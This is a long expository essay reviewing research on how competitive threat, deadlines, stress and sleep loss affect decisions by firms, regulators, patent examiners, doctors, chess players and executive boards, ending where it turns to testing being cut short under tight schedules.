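A profitable firm can still fear that a rival will overtake it. Firms set their targets partly by what comparable firms achieve, so falling behind counts as a shortfall even in a good year. If the firm has plenty of money, its survival is not in immediate doubt, and research on targets predicts that it will search for solutions and take risks. Threat rigidity predicts that it will rely on familiar responses, but these are not necessarily slow or cautious. A company that has always succeeded by releasing products early, whether phones or AI models, may respond to a threat by releasing them even earlier.

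The business scholar Clark Gilbert found similar rigidity when newspapers faced the internet. In a 2005 study he distinguished resource rigidity, which is failing to change what the firm spends money on, from routine rigidity, which is failing to change how it works. Newspapers that saw digital publishing as a threat invested in it but tended to treat their websites as copies of the printed paper. *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006) describes the paradox that firms often ignore an opportunity until it looks like a threat, and the threat then makes them more rigid. He found that a newspaper could avoid this by giving the new business to a separate unit, whose staff could see it as an opportunity.

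Later research only partly supports Gilbert. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes a replication by Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors in German bookselling and European mobile telecoms. When managers saw a possible loss, their firms moved money to the new business only if the managers also felt moderately in control. Firms could also move money when managers saw a gain and felt in control, so a threat was not necessary, contrary to what Gilbert had thought.

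Organizations can also spend more on an old approach because their leaders want to justify earlier decisions. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes how people who suffer a setback may put more money into the same plan, hoping to recover their losses. In an experiment Staw published in 1976, business students decided how much of $20 million to give to a division of an imaginary company. Students who had chosen that division for earlier funding, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million on average. Every other group gave less than $10 million, including students who saw the same bad results but had not made the earlier choice. This suggests self-justification rather than a threat from outside. A new chief executive with no stake in the old plan might abandon it if self-justification is the cause, but she would still be exposed to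 any rigidity that the threat itself produces.

A wealthy firm in a race therefore seems more likely to speed up its usual work and spend more on it than to retreat. But if researchers treat both speeding up and slowing down as rigidity, no result can count against the theory. To test the theory, they would have to record how the firm works before the threat appears, then check whether its executives consider fewer alternatives and hear from fewer people afterwards. Otherwise they could easily mistake a sensible decision to move faster for a rigid one.

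## Do deadlines make consequential decisions worse?

Researchers can tell whether a decision to move faster was sensible or harmful if they can check how the hurried decisions turned out. They can do this for some consequential decisions, such as approving a medicine, granting a patent or diagnosing a patient. But time pressure can change people's choices either by changing what they want or by causing them to make more mistakes, and the two are easy to confuse.

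### Bolder choices or more mistakes

Suppose people choose many times between a safe gamble and a risky one with about the same average payoff, and pick the risky one 40% of the time. When they have to hurry, they pick it 45% of the time. Time pressure seems to have made them bolder. But they would also reach 45% if their taste for risk stayed the same and they decided half of their choices by tossing a coin:

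0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%

Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, point out that many earlier studies could not separate these explanations because they compared only how often people took the risk. The difference between the explanations shows up when one gamble is clearly better than the other. The percentages in this table are invented and show how often people pick the risky gamble.

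| Average payoff of the risky gamble | Unhurried | Hurried and bolder | Hurried and tossing a coin half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| About the same | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Much higher | 80% | 84% | 65% |

When the risky gamble is much better, a bolder person takes it more often and a careless person takes it less often.

Olschewski and Rieskamp ran two experiments with 103 people in total, nearly all students. In the first, people had either 30 seconds or two seconds for each choice. In the second, the short limit depended on each person's speed and averaged about four seconds. Time pressure raised the share of risky choices from 36% to 40% in the first experiment and from 34% to 38% in the second. But under time pressure, that share was closer to 50% both when the risky gamble was very poor and when it was very good, as would happen if people were making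 more mistakes.

Olschewski and Rieskamp then fitted a model in which the value of a gamble is

value = average payoff + β × spread of the payoffs

The model estimates a person's attitude to risk (β, which is negative for someone who dislikes risk) and how reliably they pick the gamble with the higher value. Time pressure made people less reliable in both experiments but had no clear effect on β.

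The second experiment included some pairs of gambles in which one was better whatever a person's taste for risk. With plenty of time, students picked the worse gamble 3% of the time when it was the riskier one and 17% when it was the safer one. Under time pressure, those rates rose to 10% and 22%. If time pressure had only made students more willing to take risks, they should have picked the worse gamble less often when it was the safer one.

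A few people seemed to switch to a heuristic when hurried. In the first experiment, the model classed 4% of people as comparing single payoffs when they had plenty of time and 23% when they were hurried. The second experiment showed a similar but inconclusive increase. Most people apparently kept weighing everything, but less accurately, so the adaptive view describes only a minority.

More mistakes under time pressure could also explain some of the disagreement in earlier research. Most studies found that hurried people took more risks with possible gains, some found no change and one found more caution. Mistakes move the share of risky choices towards 50%, whether it is normally higher or lower, so someone who normally takes the risk 60% of the time will look more cautious when she makes more mistakes.

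### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the United States Congress set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The FDA had six months to review drugs that promised a significant improvement and 12 months to review the rest. Congress later shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months. The FDA could charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, it had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

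Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals clustered shortly before deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the comparison with 337 drugs, accounting for the disease each drug treats, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

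Both articles report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high for the drugs approved near a deadline.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, 2008 | Odds ratio, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 3.3 |
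| Company stopped selling one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5 runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

Clark Nardinelli and two other FDA staff members replied in the same journal in 2008, disputing both the data and the result. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data showed severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The correction lowers the odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between the drugs, from about 5.3 to 3.4.

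Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others. If four of the 13 were in the wrong group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is why the two sides argued so hard about individual drugs.

They did not settle the dispute. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2011 article also contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that little of the easily measured information in an FDA review was associated with later problems, and concluded that reviewers might not have been able to prevent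 them.

But in the same year, Nicholas Downing and colleagues did find a link. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes their study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had significantly more safety problems. Downing and colleagues also counted FDA safety announcements, which gave them 123 events to analyse instead of a few dozen. They found fewer problems among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because reviewers finish early when a drug is straightforward, so a short review is not necessarily careless.

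*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But the law brought more reviewers as well as deadlines, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines. If the new staff improved most reviews and the deadlines made some worse, the overall rate of warnings could stay the same. Nardinelli co-wrote both this study and the 2017 one, and Carpenter led both articles that first reported the link, so each side has less independent support than the number of papers suggests. Downing's study is useful partly because it came from another group.

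### Were the drugs different?

Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers probably approve the easiest drugs well before the deadline and spend longer on those with worrying results. The drugs left near the deadline would then be riskier even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs on their known characteristics, but reviewers may have had doubts that do not appear in any database.

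Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA writes the label and consults outside experts. They cite a 2003 government survey in which FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. They also found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to its expert committees once it had deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed even less likely to go to a committee, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

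Regulators also hurry without a legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. About 19% came in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs, although the American result was only marginally significant with the fullest controls. The difference was larger in years when regulators approved an unusually large share in December. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the end of the year.

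The researchers considered whether companies timed their applications to get an easy review in December. They worked out when each American drug was due for a decision and found that drugs due in December had no more reported side effects than others. This counts against the idea, but it is also a problem for the researchers' own explanation. If rushing in December makes reviews worse, drugs due that month should do at least slightly worse, because they are presumably more likely than other drugs to be approved in December. The drugs that regulators actually approved in December may have differed in some other way.

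Cohen and colleagues estimate that December drug approvals lead to 1,400 or more additional deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. To get the lower figure, they multiply 77 drugs approved each December by about 1,200 reports of side effects per drug and a 20% increase, which gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. They then apply the share of American reports that involve a death, about 7.6%. This assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths and that the December timing caused the increase, and neither is certain. They also could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a quicker review could produce more side effects and still do more good than harm.

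### Patent examiners who get less time

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman avoided much of this uncertainty by studying officials who lose time for a reason unrelated to the case in front of them. Their paper, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), tracks individual examiners at the US patent office through their promotions. The office sets the hours for each application according to the technology and the examiner's grade. Each promotion reduces the hours, because the office expects experienced examiners to work faster. If a mid-grade examiner (GS-12) gets 20 hours for an application, a junior one (GS-7) would get about 29 and a senior one (GS-14) about 15.

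An examiner has to grant a patent unless she finds a reason to refuse it. She searches for earlier inventions that would show the applicant's invention is not new or is an obvious step from what already existed. If she stops searching early, she may miss the document that would have justified a refusal. Unlike hurried students choosing between gambles, she will therefore tend to err in one direction, by granting patents she should have refused.

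Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotions, patent examiners searched less, made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, and granted more patents. To check whether the extra patents deserved approval, Frakes and Wasserman looked at applications that inventors had also filed in Europe and Japan. The extra patents were approved less often there, which suggests that many were weak.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the drug studies because it compares each examiner with herself. If the office promotes people who are naturally generous, they should have been generous before the promotion too. Frakes and Wasserman could also separate the effect of a promotion from that of experience, because examiners gain experience gradually, while the time they get for each application drops at each promotion, and they reach a given grade after different lengths of service. Examiners mostly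 don't choose their applications, so they are unlikely to have received better inventions just because they were promoted.

Promoted examiners may also feel more confident, and senior examiners need less approval from a supervisor. But grant rates also rose with promotions at lower grades, where supervision changes less, so reduced supervision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Patent examiners' grant rates rose when they had less time. Rates should not have risen if examiners had learned to work faster without losing quality, as the patent office assumes. They were trained and doing a familiar job, but they still did it less thoroughly. However, most patents never reach a court, so an examiner can grant weak ones for years without learning that she should have searched for longer.

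### Doctors who have to hurry

Experiments on diagnosis can control both the time and the cases. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues gave 42 trainee specialists in Saudi Arabia eight written cases and repeatedly told half of the trainees that they were behind schedule. Those trainees averaged 96 seconds per case, against 152 for the others. Their average accuracy score was 0.33 out of 1, against 0.51, which means they made about 37% more errors.

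In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found that trainee doctors told to work quickly were about as accurate as those told to be careful and thorough. About 200 trainees in Canada diagnosed 20 written cases. The quick group took about 69 seconds per case and the careful group about 89, but both were right about 45% of the time. In *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (2015), Sandra Monteiro and colleagues tested experienced emergency physicians as well as trainees. The physicians were much more accurate, but telling people to hurry made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

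The results may conflict partly because the Saudi trainees lost more time. The table compares the diagnosis experiments with the second gambling experiment, using odds ratios calculated from the published averages. For diagnosis, the accuracy score is treated as the share of correct answers.

| Task | Reduction in time spent | Odds ratio for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, when the worse one was riskier | 43% | 3.1 |
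| Gambles, when the worse one was safer | 43% | 1.4 |
| Diagnosis, told they were behind schedule | 37% | 2.1 |
| Diagnosis, told to work quickly | 22% | 1.0 |

This fits Payne and colleagues' finding that people can cope with a mild time limit by working a little faster. But four results from such different tasks can't establish a threshold. The Saudi trainees also heard repeatedly that they were falling behind, which may have worried as well as hurried them. Someone who is told to be quick can still slow down for a difficult case, but someone who is already late may feel that she can't.

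Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. The patient's record is already complete in these experiments, so a hurried doctor cannot forget to ask about an allergy or decide not to order a scan. In practice, time pressure could do more damage by reducing the information doctors collect than by changing how they interpret it.

### Chess moves under the clock

Chess lets researchers assess large numbers of decisions by skilled people, because a computer can evaluate every move. *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (Chabris and Hearst, 2003) compared hundreds of fast and slow games by the same 23 grandmasters. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in the fast games, and the blunders were bigger.

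In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns (2004) studied tournaments in which players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81% of the differences in players' overall skill ratings. This shows that the best players were still the best when everyone had to hurry, but not that experts barely need time to think, as people sometimes conclude. The ranking could stay exactly the same even if every player made twice as many mistakes.

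Thinking for longer does help experts. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the first move that chess players considered with the one they chose after more thought. Both experts and weaker players improved on their first idea, whether the problem was easy or hard. So an expert's first idea can be very good, as Klein's research suggests, and more thought can still improve on it.

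How much extra time helps a chess player depends on the position. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2016) analysed millions of games, focusing on positions with few enough pieces that computers have worked out the perfect move. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or remaining time. Blunders became much more common when players had only a few seconds left, but a few extra seconds made little difference to players who had more time than that. Players with enough time for a routine move may therefore have far too little when the position becomes difficult.

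### When people can afford to hurry

Skill improves hurried decisions, but more time can still help. A grandmaster with one minute will beat most amateurs with an hour, but she will play worse than she would have with more time. A deadline's effect is the difference between how well the same person decides with and without it. By that measure, grandmasters and patent examiners both do worse under time pressure, despite years of practice. Monteiro's emergency physicians showed no measurable decline, but they didn't have to give up much time.

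People seem to adjust to a time limit with practice if the limit stays the same. In the experiment by Payne and colleagues, students choosing between gambles recovered their accuracy after about ten hurried choices. Patent examiners had far more practice but did not make up for their lost hours. Unlike the students, who could see all the information they needed within seconds, examiners have to search for theirs, and they cannot learn from practice what is in a document they have not opened.

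Feedback may also matter, because it shows people what they lose by hurrying. A chess player who moves too fast often discovers the mistake a few moves later, and Howard found that skilled players learn to save their time for the positions that need it. An FDA reviewer knows at once when she has missed a deadline but may not learn for years that a label lacked a warning. However, none of these researchers varied the quality of feedback while keeping everything else the same, so its importance is inferred from comparing very different jobs.

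The adaptive view therefore holds up best when people lose only a little time, have the information in front of them and can slow down for hard cases. When they lose a lot of time, mistakes increase even among experts, as the degradation view holds. The patent study suggests that officials' decisions can also get worse when their judgment is sound, because they don't have time to find facts that would change their minds.

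## Do laboratory stress results apply to executives under long competition?

The patent examiners and drug reviewers were short of time, but nobody measured how stressed they were. Experiments on acute stress make people tense but usually don't hurry their decisions. An executive whose company has been racing its rivals for two years is in neither situation. Whether the laboratory results apply to her depends first on how reliable they are for the students who took part, and some of the best-known results are small or have not held up.

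### What stress does to thinking

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 people. The experimenters put some people through a stressor such as the Trier test or ice water, then tested one or more abilities that complex thinking relies on, including working memory, cognitive flexibility and inhibition. Cognitive flexibility is how easily people switch to a new rule. In a common test, people sort cards by a rule that changes along the way, and an inflexible person keeps using the old one. Inhibition includes ignoring distractions and holding back automatic responses.

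The table gives the effect of stress in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The last column shows the percentage of unstressed people whom the average stressed person would outperform, calculated from g by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It would be 50% if stress had no effect.

| Ability | People tested | Effect of stress (g) | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1,353 | −0.20 | 42% |
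| Cognitive flexibility | 280 | −0.30 | 38% |
| Ignoring distractions | About 1,100 for both kinds of inhibition | −0.21 | 42% |
| Stopping an automatic response | (same group) | +0.30 | 62% |

These effects are small enough that an executive and her colleagues might never notice them, but the effect on working memory varied widely between tasks. It was −0.30 when people had a lot to remember and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when they had little to remember. More severe stressors also did more harm. Stress should therefore impair someone who has to keep the terms of a complicated merger in her head more than someone who has them on a page in front of her.

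The two results on inhibition fit poorly with Easterbrook's theory. If arousal makes people drop the least relevant cues first, stressed people should be better at ignoring distractions, but they were worse. But this result depends on how researchers classify the tests. Dang (2017), in a commentary also called *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had put many of them in the wrong category. For example, Dang counts repeating back a list as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research and that the evidence for Dang's alternative was weak.

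The result on flexibility comes from only six studies, with an average of 47 people each. If the true effect is 0.30, an experiment that splits that many people into two equal groups will detect it only about one time in six. When it does, it will exaggerate the effect, because with so few people the difference must be about 0.59 to be statistically significant. Shields and colleagues calculate that a reliable test needs 330 people. We should expect contradictory results from smaller experiments, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* does report a short-lived improvement.

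### Students who decided better under stress

Memory and flexibility contribute to decisions, but a person can lose a little of both and still decide well. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) reported an experiment with 119 students in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*. A group version of the Trier test was given to 61 of them, while the other 58 read a scientific article aloud in a low voice and did some arithmetic without being judged. About 15 minutes later, all the students took a test of decision-making competence. It checks, for example, whether people give the same answer when a question emphasizes the benefits of a choice as when it emphasizes the drawbacks, and how accurately they judge their own knowledge.

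The stressed students did better, averaging about 106 on a scale that gave the unstressed students an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to Shields and colleagues, earlier research found roughly the same difference between people in high-level leadership positions and other healthy adults.

One possible reason is that competence depends partly on stopping automatic responses, and stress seems to make people better at that. But the difference was only just significant (p = 0.038), and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to large (0.03 to 0.79 standard deviations). Scores also varied more among the stressed students, so some probably gained much more than others.

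The test also measures whether people can work out a good decision, but they may not act on it. Shields and colleagues suggest that stress can make rewards more tempting and bad moods more intense, leading people to do things they know are unwise. They also doubt that the benefit extends to chronic stress. An executive may therefore think clearly soon after a hostile press conference but still decide badly after a hard year.

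### Risk, patience and reward

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty covered 32 datasets from 1,829 people. Stress made choices slightly riskier, more focused on rewards and less advantageous, with an overall effect of 0.17 standard deviations. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* notes that the effect was significant only in tasks where taking more risk was a mistake. It was 0.26 in those tasks and practically zero in others.

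Starcke and Brand offered two explanations. Stress may change the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and so make people chase large, immediate rewards. It may also weaken control by the front of the brain, so that people choose unsystematically and without considering every option, as Keinan's students did.

The pattern fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Random mistakes move the share of risky choices towards 50%, as Olschewski and Rieskamp showed for time pressure. They would therefore make stressed people look bolder in tasks where calm people mostly avoid the risk, but would not change the share of risky choices where calm people take the risk about half the time. A pooled average cannot show whether stressed people made such mistakes.

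Individual studies disagree about whether stress makes people take more or fewer risks. *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* cites several in which stressed men chose riskier lotteries and stressed women chose safer ones. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists others that found the reverse or no difference between the sexes, and itself reports that men and women whose cortisol rose less made riskier choices. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study from 2025, people took fewer risks just after stress. They chose between a certain win and a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning, and may have preferred the certain win because it took less thought.

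A more popular idea is that stressed people grab what they can get now. Researchers test it with choices such as €20 today or €40 in a month, and describe a person's impatience by a discount rate, k:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A person with a discount rate (k) of 0.02 per day values €40 in 30 days at 40 ÷ 1.6 = €25 today, so she waits for it rather than taking €20 now. With a k of 0.05, she values it at 40 ÷ 2.5 = €16 and takes the €20.

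*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 people. On average, stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations more impatient, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 more impatient to 0.20 less, so a substantial effect can't be ruled out. Much of this average comes from one experiment with an unusually large result. Without it, the difference was 0.03, with an interval from 0.17 more impatient to 0.11 less. This is better evidence that acute stress has little or no effect on patience with money, at least in the first two hours.

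A 2014 meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. But most of its studies asked people how stressful their lives were instead of putting them under stress, and people with little money may be both more stressed and more in need of cash today. The link could still be real for long-term stress, but these studies cannot show which causes which.

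Research on stress and rewards has found no simple rule either. In *Effects of acute stress on reward processing*, Schettino, Tarmati and colleagues (2024) combined studies of rodents and humans and found no uniform effect in either group. The results seemed to depend on how long the stressor lasted and whether the reward was food or a drug. They also found signs of publication bias and large unexplained differences between studies. These experiments give little support to the claim that stress makes executives seek quick rewards.

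### Do stressed people fall back on habits?

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported in 2009 and 2010 that stress makes people act out of habit. Their participants learned to choose symbols on a screen to get small drinks, such as orange juice or chocolate milk, and then ate oranges or chocolate pudding until they were full. Those who were full of oranges had no reason to keep choosing the symbol for orange juice. Unstressed people chose it less, but stressed people kept choosing it, as if they no longer connected the choice with what they wanted.

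This would matter a lot for a company in a long competition, because conditions change and a response that worked last year may no longer be worth making. It would also give threat rigidity a basis in individual psychology.

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) published their plans in advance and repeated both experiments as exactly as they could, with 80 people in one and 95 in the other. Stress made no difference, but even the unstressed people kept choosing the drink they had just had their fill of. The replications could neither confirm nor refute the original claim, because there was no adjustment for stress to disrupt. Smeets and colleagues suspect the meal may have put people off both drinks.

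Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a test that did produce habits. They taught 129 people which keys changed the colour on a screen, then stressed half of them with either the Trier test or ice water combined with social pressure. Everyone then pressed keys 784 times to win or keep small amounts of money, until particular pictures prompted particular keys. After the money stopped, people had to produce a given colour, which sometimes required the trained key and sometimes the other one. A strong habit causes slower responses and more errors when the colour requires the other key.

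Stressed and unstressed people had equally strong habits. The experiments had an 89% chance of detecting even a small effect on errors and a higher chance of detecting one on response times, so their failure to find an effect is more informative than that of Smeets and colleagues. How much people's cortisol rose and how much chronic stress they reported made no difference.

Zwosta and colleagues review earlier studies that found a shift towards habit only in some people, such as those with poor working memory or a large cortisol response. One study found it only in people under both acute and chronic stress. Some of these effects may be real, but researchers who check many subgroups are likely to find an effect in at least one by chance. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* supports the original claim with recordings of brain activity,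 in which stressed people showed weaker signs of having the outcome in mind. This makes the proposed mechanism more plausible, but it does not show that stressed people generally choose worse. A general shift towards habit after half an hour of stress now looks doubtful.

### From minutes to months

Months of pressure could have the opposite effect on risk-taking from half an hour of stress. In 2014 Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues gave volunteers cortisol for eight days, raising their levels about as much as the researchers had previously seen in financial traders when markets became volatile. The volunteers became more averse to risk. If executives respond the same way, a long contest should make them more cautious than they were at the start.

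*Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* describes this as an effect of chronic stress, but the volunteers took cortisol and faced no threat. The difference matters because Shields and colleagues found that stress impaired the three abilities overall, while doses of cortisol, which usually raise the hormone far more than stress does, had no overall effect. Cortisol harmed working memory at first but improved it after about an hour, whereas the harm from stress grew with time. Prolonged pressure can also leave people strained after their cortisol response has faded, so eight days of extra cortisol may resemble their situation even less.

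A cautious executive also has to judge which option is safer. Delaying the launch may seem safer if she is thinking mainly about a faulty product, but launching now may seem safer if she fears that a rival will take the whole market. Greater risk aversion could therefore speed up a decision or slow it down, depending on which danger she has in mind, and lottery experiments cannot show which danger that will be.

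Long periods of pressure may make people more likely to act out of habit, an effect that short stress hardly produces. In 2012, José Soares and colleagues compared students who had been through a long period of exam stress with others of the same age and sex. The stressed students kept making choices whose rewards had lost their value. After six weeks without the stress, they again chose according to what they wanted, and the changes in their brains had also reversed.

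Months of exam revision come closer to a long competition than any Trier test does, and the students' recovery suggests that the damage need not be permanent. But nobody assigned the students to exams at random, and revision also means long hours indoors and perhaps too little sleep. When the students improved, they were also taking the test for the second time. The method also relied on making a reward less attractive, which Smeets and colleagues later struggled to make work even with calm people.

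Executives under long pressure also face sudden crises, so the effect of short stress on people who are already worn down may be what matters. In *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility*, Knauft, Waldron and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which people sorted cards after holding a hand in ice water. The effect on their sorting depended on how stressful they had been finding their lives. Experiments that exclude chronically stressed people to get a cleaner result may therefore give a poor estimate of how acute stress affects executives.

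Researchers can randomly assign sleep loss more easily than other parts of prolonged pressure. In 1999 Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten trained and highly motivated people play a realistic marketing game during two 36-hour periods, one with sleep and one without. After more than 30 hours awake, the players thought more rigidly, repeated their mistakes and had trouble grasping that the situation had changed, until their play collapsed. They could still reason about a written text as well as before. A sleepless executive might therefore understand a report but fail to see that it requires a new plan.

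Few executives stay awake for 36 hours, but many sleep too little for weeks. In an experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues kept people in a laboratory for 14 nights. Those limited to six hours or less in bed got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, largely without noticing. By the end, they did as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. The tests were simple and did not involve business decisions, so the results do not show how much worse a tired executive's choices become. But they are good evidence that some of the harm from long pressure builds up over days, which an experiment lasting one afternoon would miss.

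### From students to leaders

The average age of participants in the experiments that Forbes and colleagues pooled ranged from about 19 to 28. Companies choose their senior executives from people who have worked under pressure for decades, and those who cope badly have had many chances to leave. This selection should weaken the effects of stress among executives. Some studies suggest that stress makes people fall back on habits mainly if they have poor working memory. If so, few chief executives should be affected.

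Age may also weaken the effects of stress. In experiments on older adults, acute stress has had no clear effect on executive functions, the broad set of abilities that Shields and colleagues studied, and has if anything slightly improved working memory. Most executives are younger than these adults and older than the students, so neither group is an ideal guide.

In 2012, Gary Sherman and colleagues studied leaders, including military officers and government officials. The leaders had lower cortisol and reported less anxiety than nonleaders. Among the leaders, those with more authority had lower cortisol and less anxiety, and their greater sense of control appeared to account for this.

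The leaders' own reports make it less likely that their lower cortisol reflects a hormonal response worn out by long strain. The study cannot show whether having authority makes people calmer or whether calmer people are more likely to gain it. This matters little for whether student results apply to leaders, because either way the people in charge are less stressed than the average employee.

Sherman and colleagues measured leaders in ordinary times, so their study would not detect the effects of a long competition. An executive who controls her own organization may have no control over when a competitor launches a product or when investors lose patience. In the laboratory, cortisol rises most when people cannot control the situation and others can judge their performance badly. A long competition could therefore take away the sense of control that seems to protect leaders.

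Experience could also protect executives by making decisions familiar. An executive who knows at once what a set of figures means needs less working memory to deal with them, and stress did little harm when the demand on working memory was low. But this helps only with decisions she has made many times before. The choices that decide a long competition are often new, such as whether to abandon a product that made the company successful.

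### When the worry is about the decision

Students in the Trier test fear looking foolish in a speech and then choose between unrelated lotteries, whereas an executive is usually worried about the matter she is deciding. Forbes and colleagues point out that stress could affect choices more when the stressor and the choice concern the same thing, but they found no studies of patience with money that tested this.

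Shields and colleagues describe a widely held theory that stress moves a person's limited mental resources towards whatever is causing the stress. If so, an executive worried about a rival's new product should think more carefully than usual about the rival and less carefully about everything else. She might analyse the rival's prices very well but overlook a fault in her own product. The lotteries used in laboratories are unrelated to the source of the stress, so they would show only the harm. Stress could therefore improve people's thinking about whatever is worrying them, but stressed people are worse at ignoring distractions, which is a reason to doubt that stress focuses attention so neatly.

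### From one person to a board

Executives often decide in groups, while most of these experiments test people alone. A group can correct a member's mistakes, but how well depends on how many members are under stress. Suppose five executives vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the majority is right if stress lowers a member's accuracy to 65%.

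| Members under stress | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 82.4% |
| All five | 76.5% |

When one of the five members is stressed, the group's accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. This resembles the Cuban missile crisis, in which other advisers took over from two who could not cope. When all five are stressed, the group's accuracy falls by seven points, more than the five that each member loses, though the group is still right more often than a calm person deciding alone. A long competition puts the whole board under the same pressure, so the last row, where all five are stressed, may be more realistic.

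The calculation also assumes that members judge independently, and stress could change that. They may all adopt the chief executive's view, in which case five votes carry little more information than one. Or they may listen to each other more, as Driskell and Salas found in their small groups, and catch mistakes that would survive a vote.

Executives can also revise many of their decisions, unlike a laboratory participant who chooses a lottery once. A board that approves a new factory in March can review the plans in June, after the latest crisis has passed and its members have slept. That should weaken the effect of any single stressful day. It helps less if the pressure lasts until June, because revising a decision requires noticing that the situation has changed and giving up a rule that used to work. Both abilities suffered in the card-sorting tests and in Harrison and Horne's marketing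 game.

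## Why engineering organizations skip verification when a schedule is tight

Even a calm, rested board can approve a dangerous product if nobody has tested it properly. Verification, the tests and reviews meant to find faults before anyone uses a product, mostly happens at the end of a project, so it gets whatever time is left after the earlier work.

Suppose a team plans to spend ten weeks building a product and four weeks testing it. Building takes three weeks longer than planned, but the company keeps the release date, so one week of testing remains. Suppose also that after t weeks the testers have found this share of the faults:

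share found = 1 − e^(−0.5t)

The rate of 0.5 is only illustrative. Some products give up their faults much faster than others.

| Weeks of testing | Share of faults found | Lost by giving up one more week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.5% | |
| 3 | 77.7% | 8.8 points |
| 2 | 63.2% | 14.5 points |
| 1 | 39.3% | 23.9 points |

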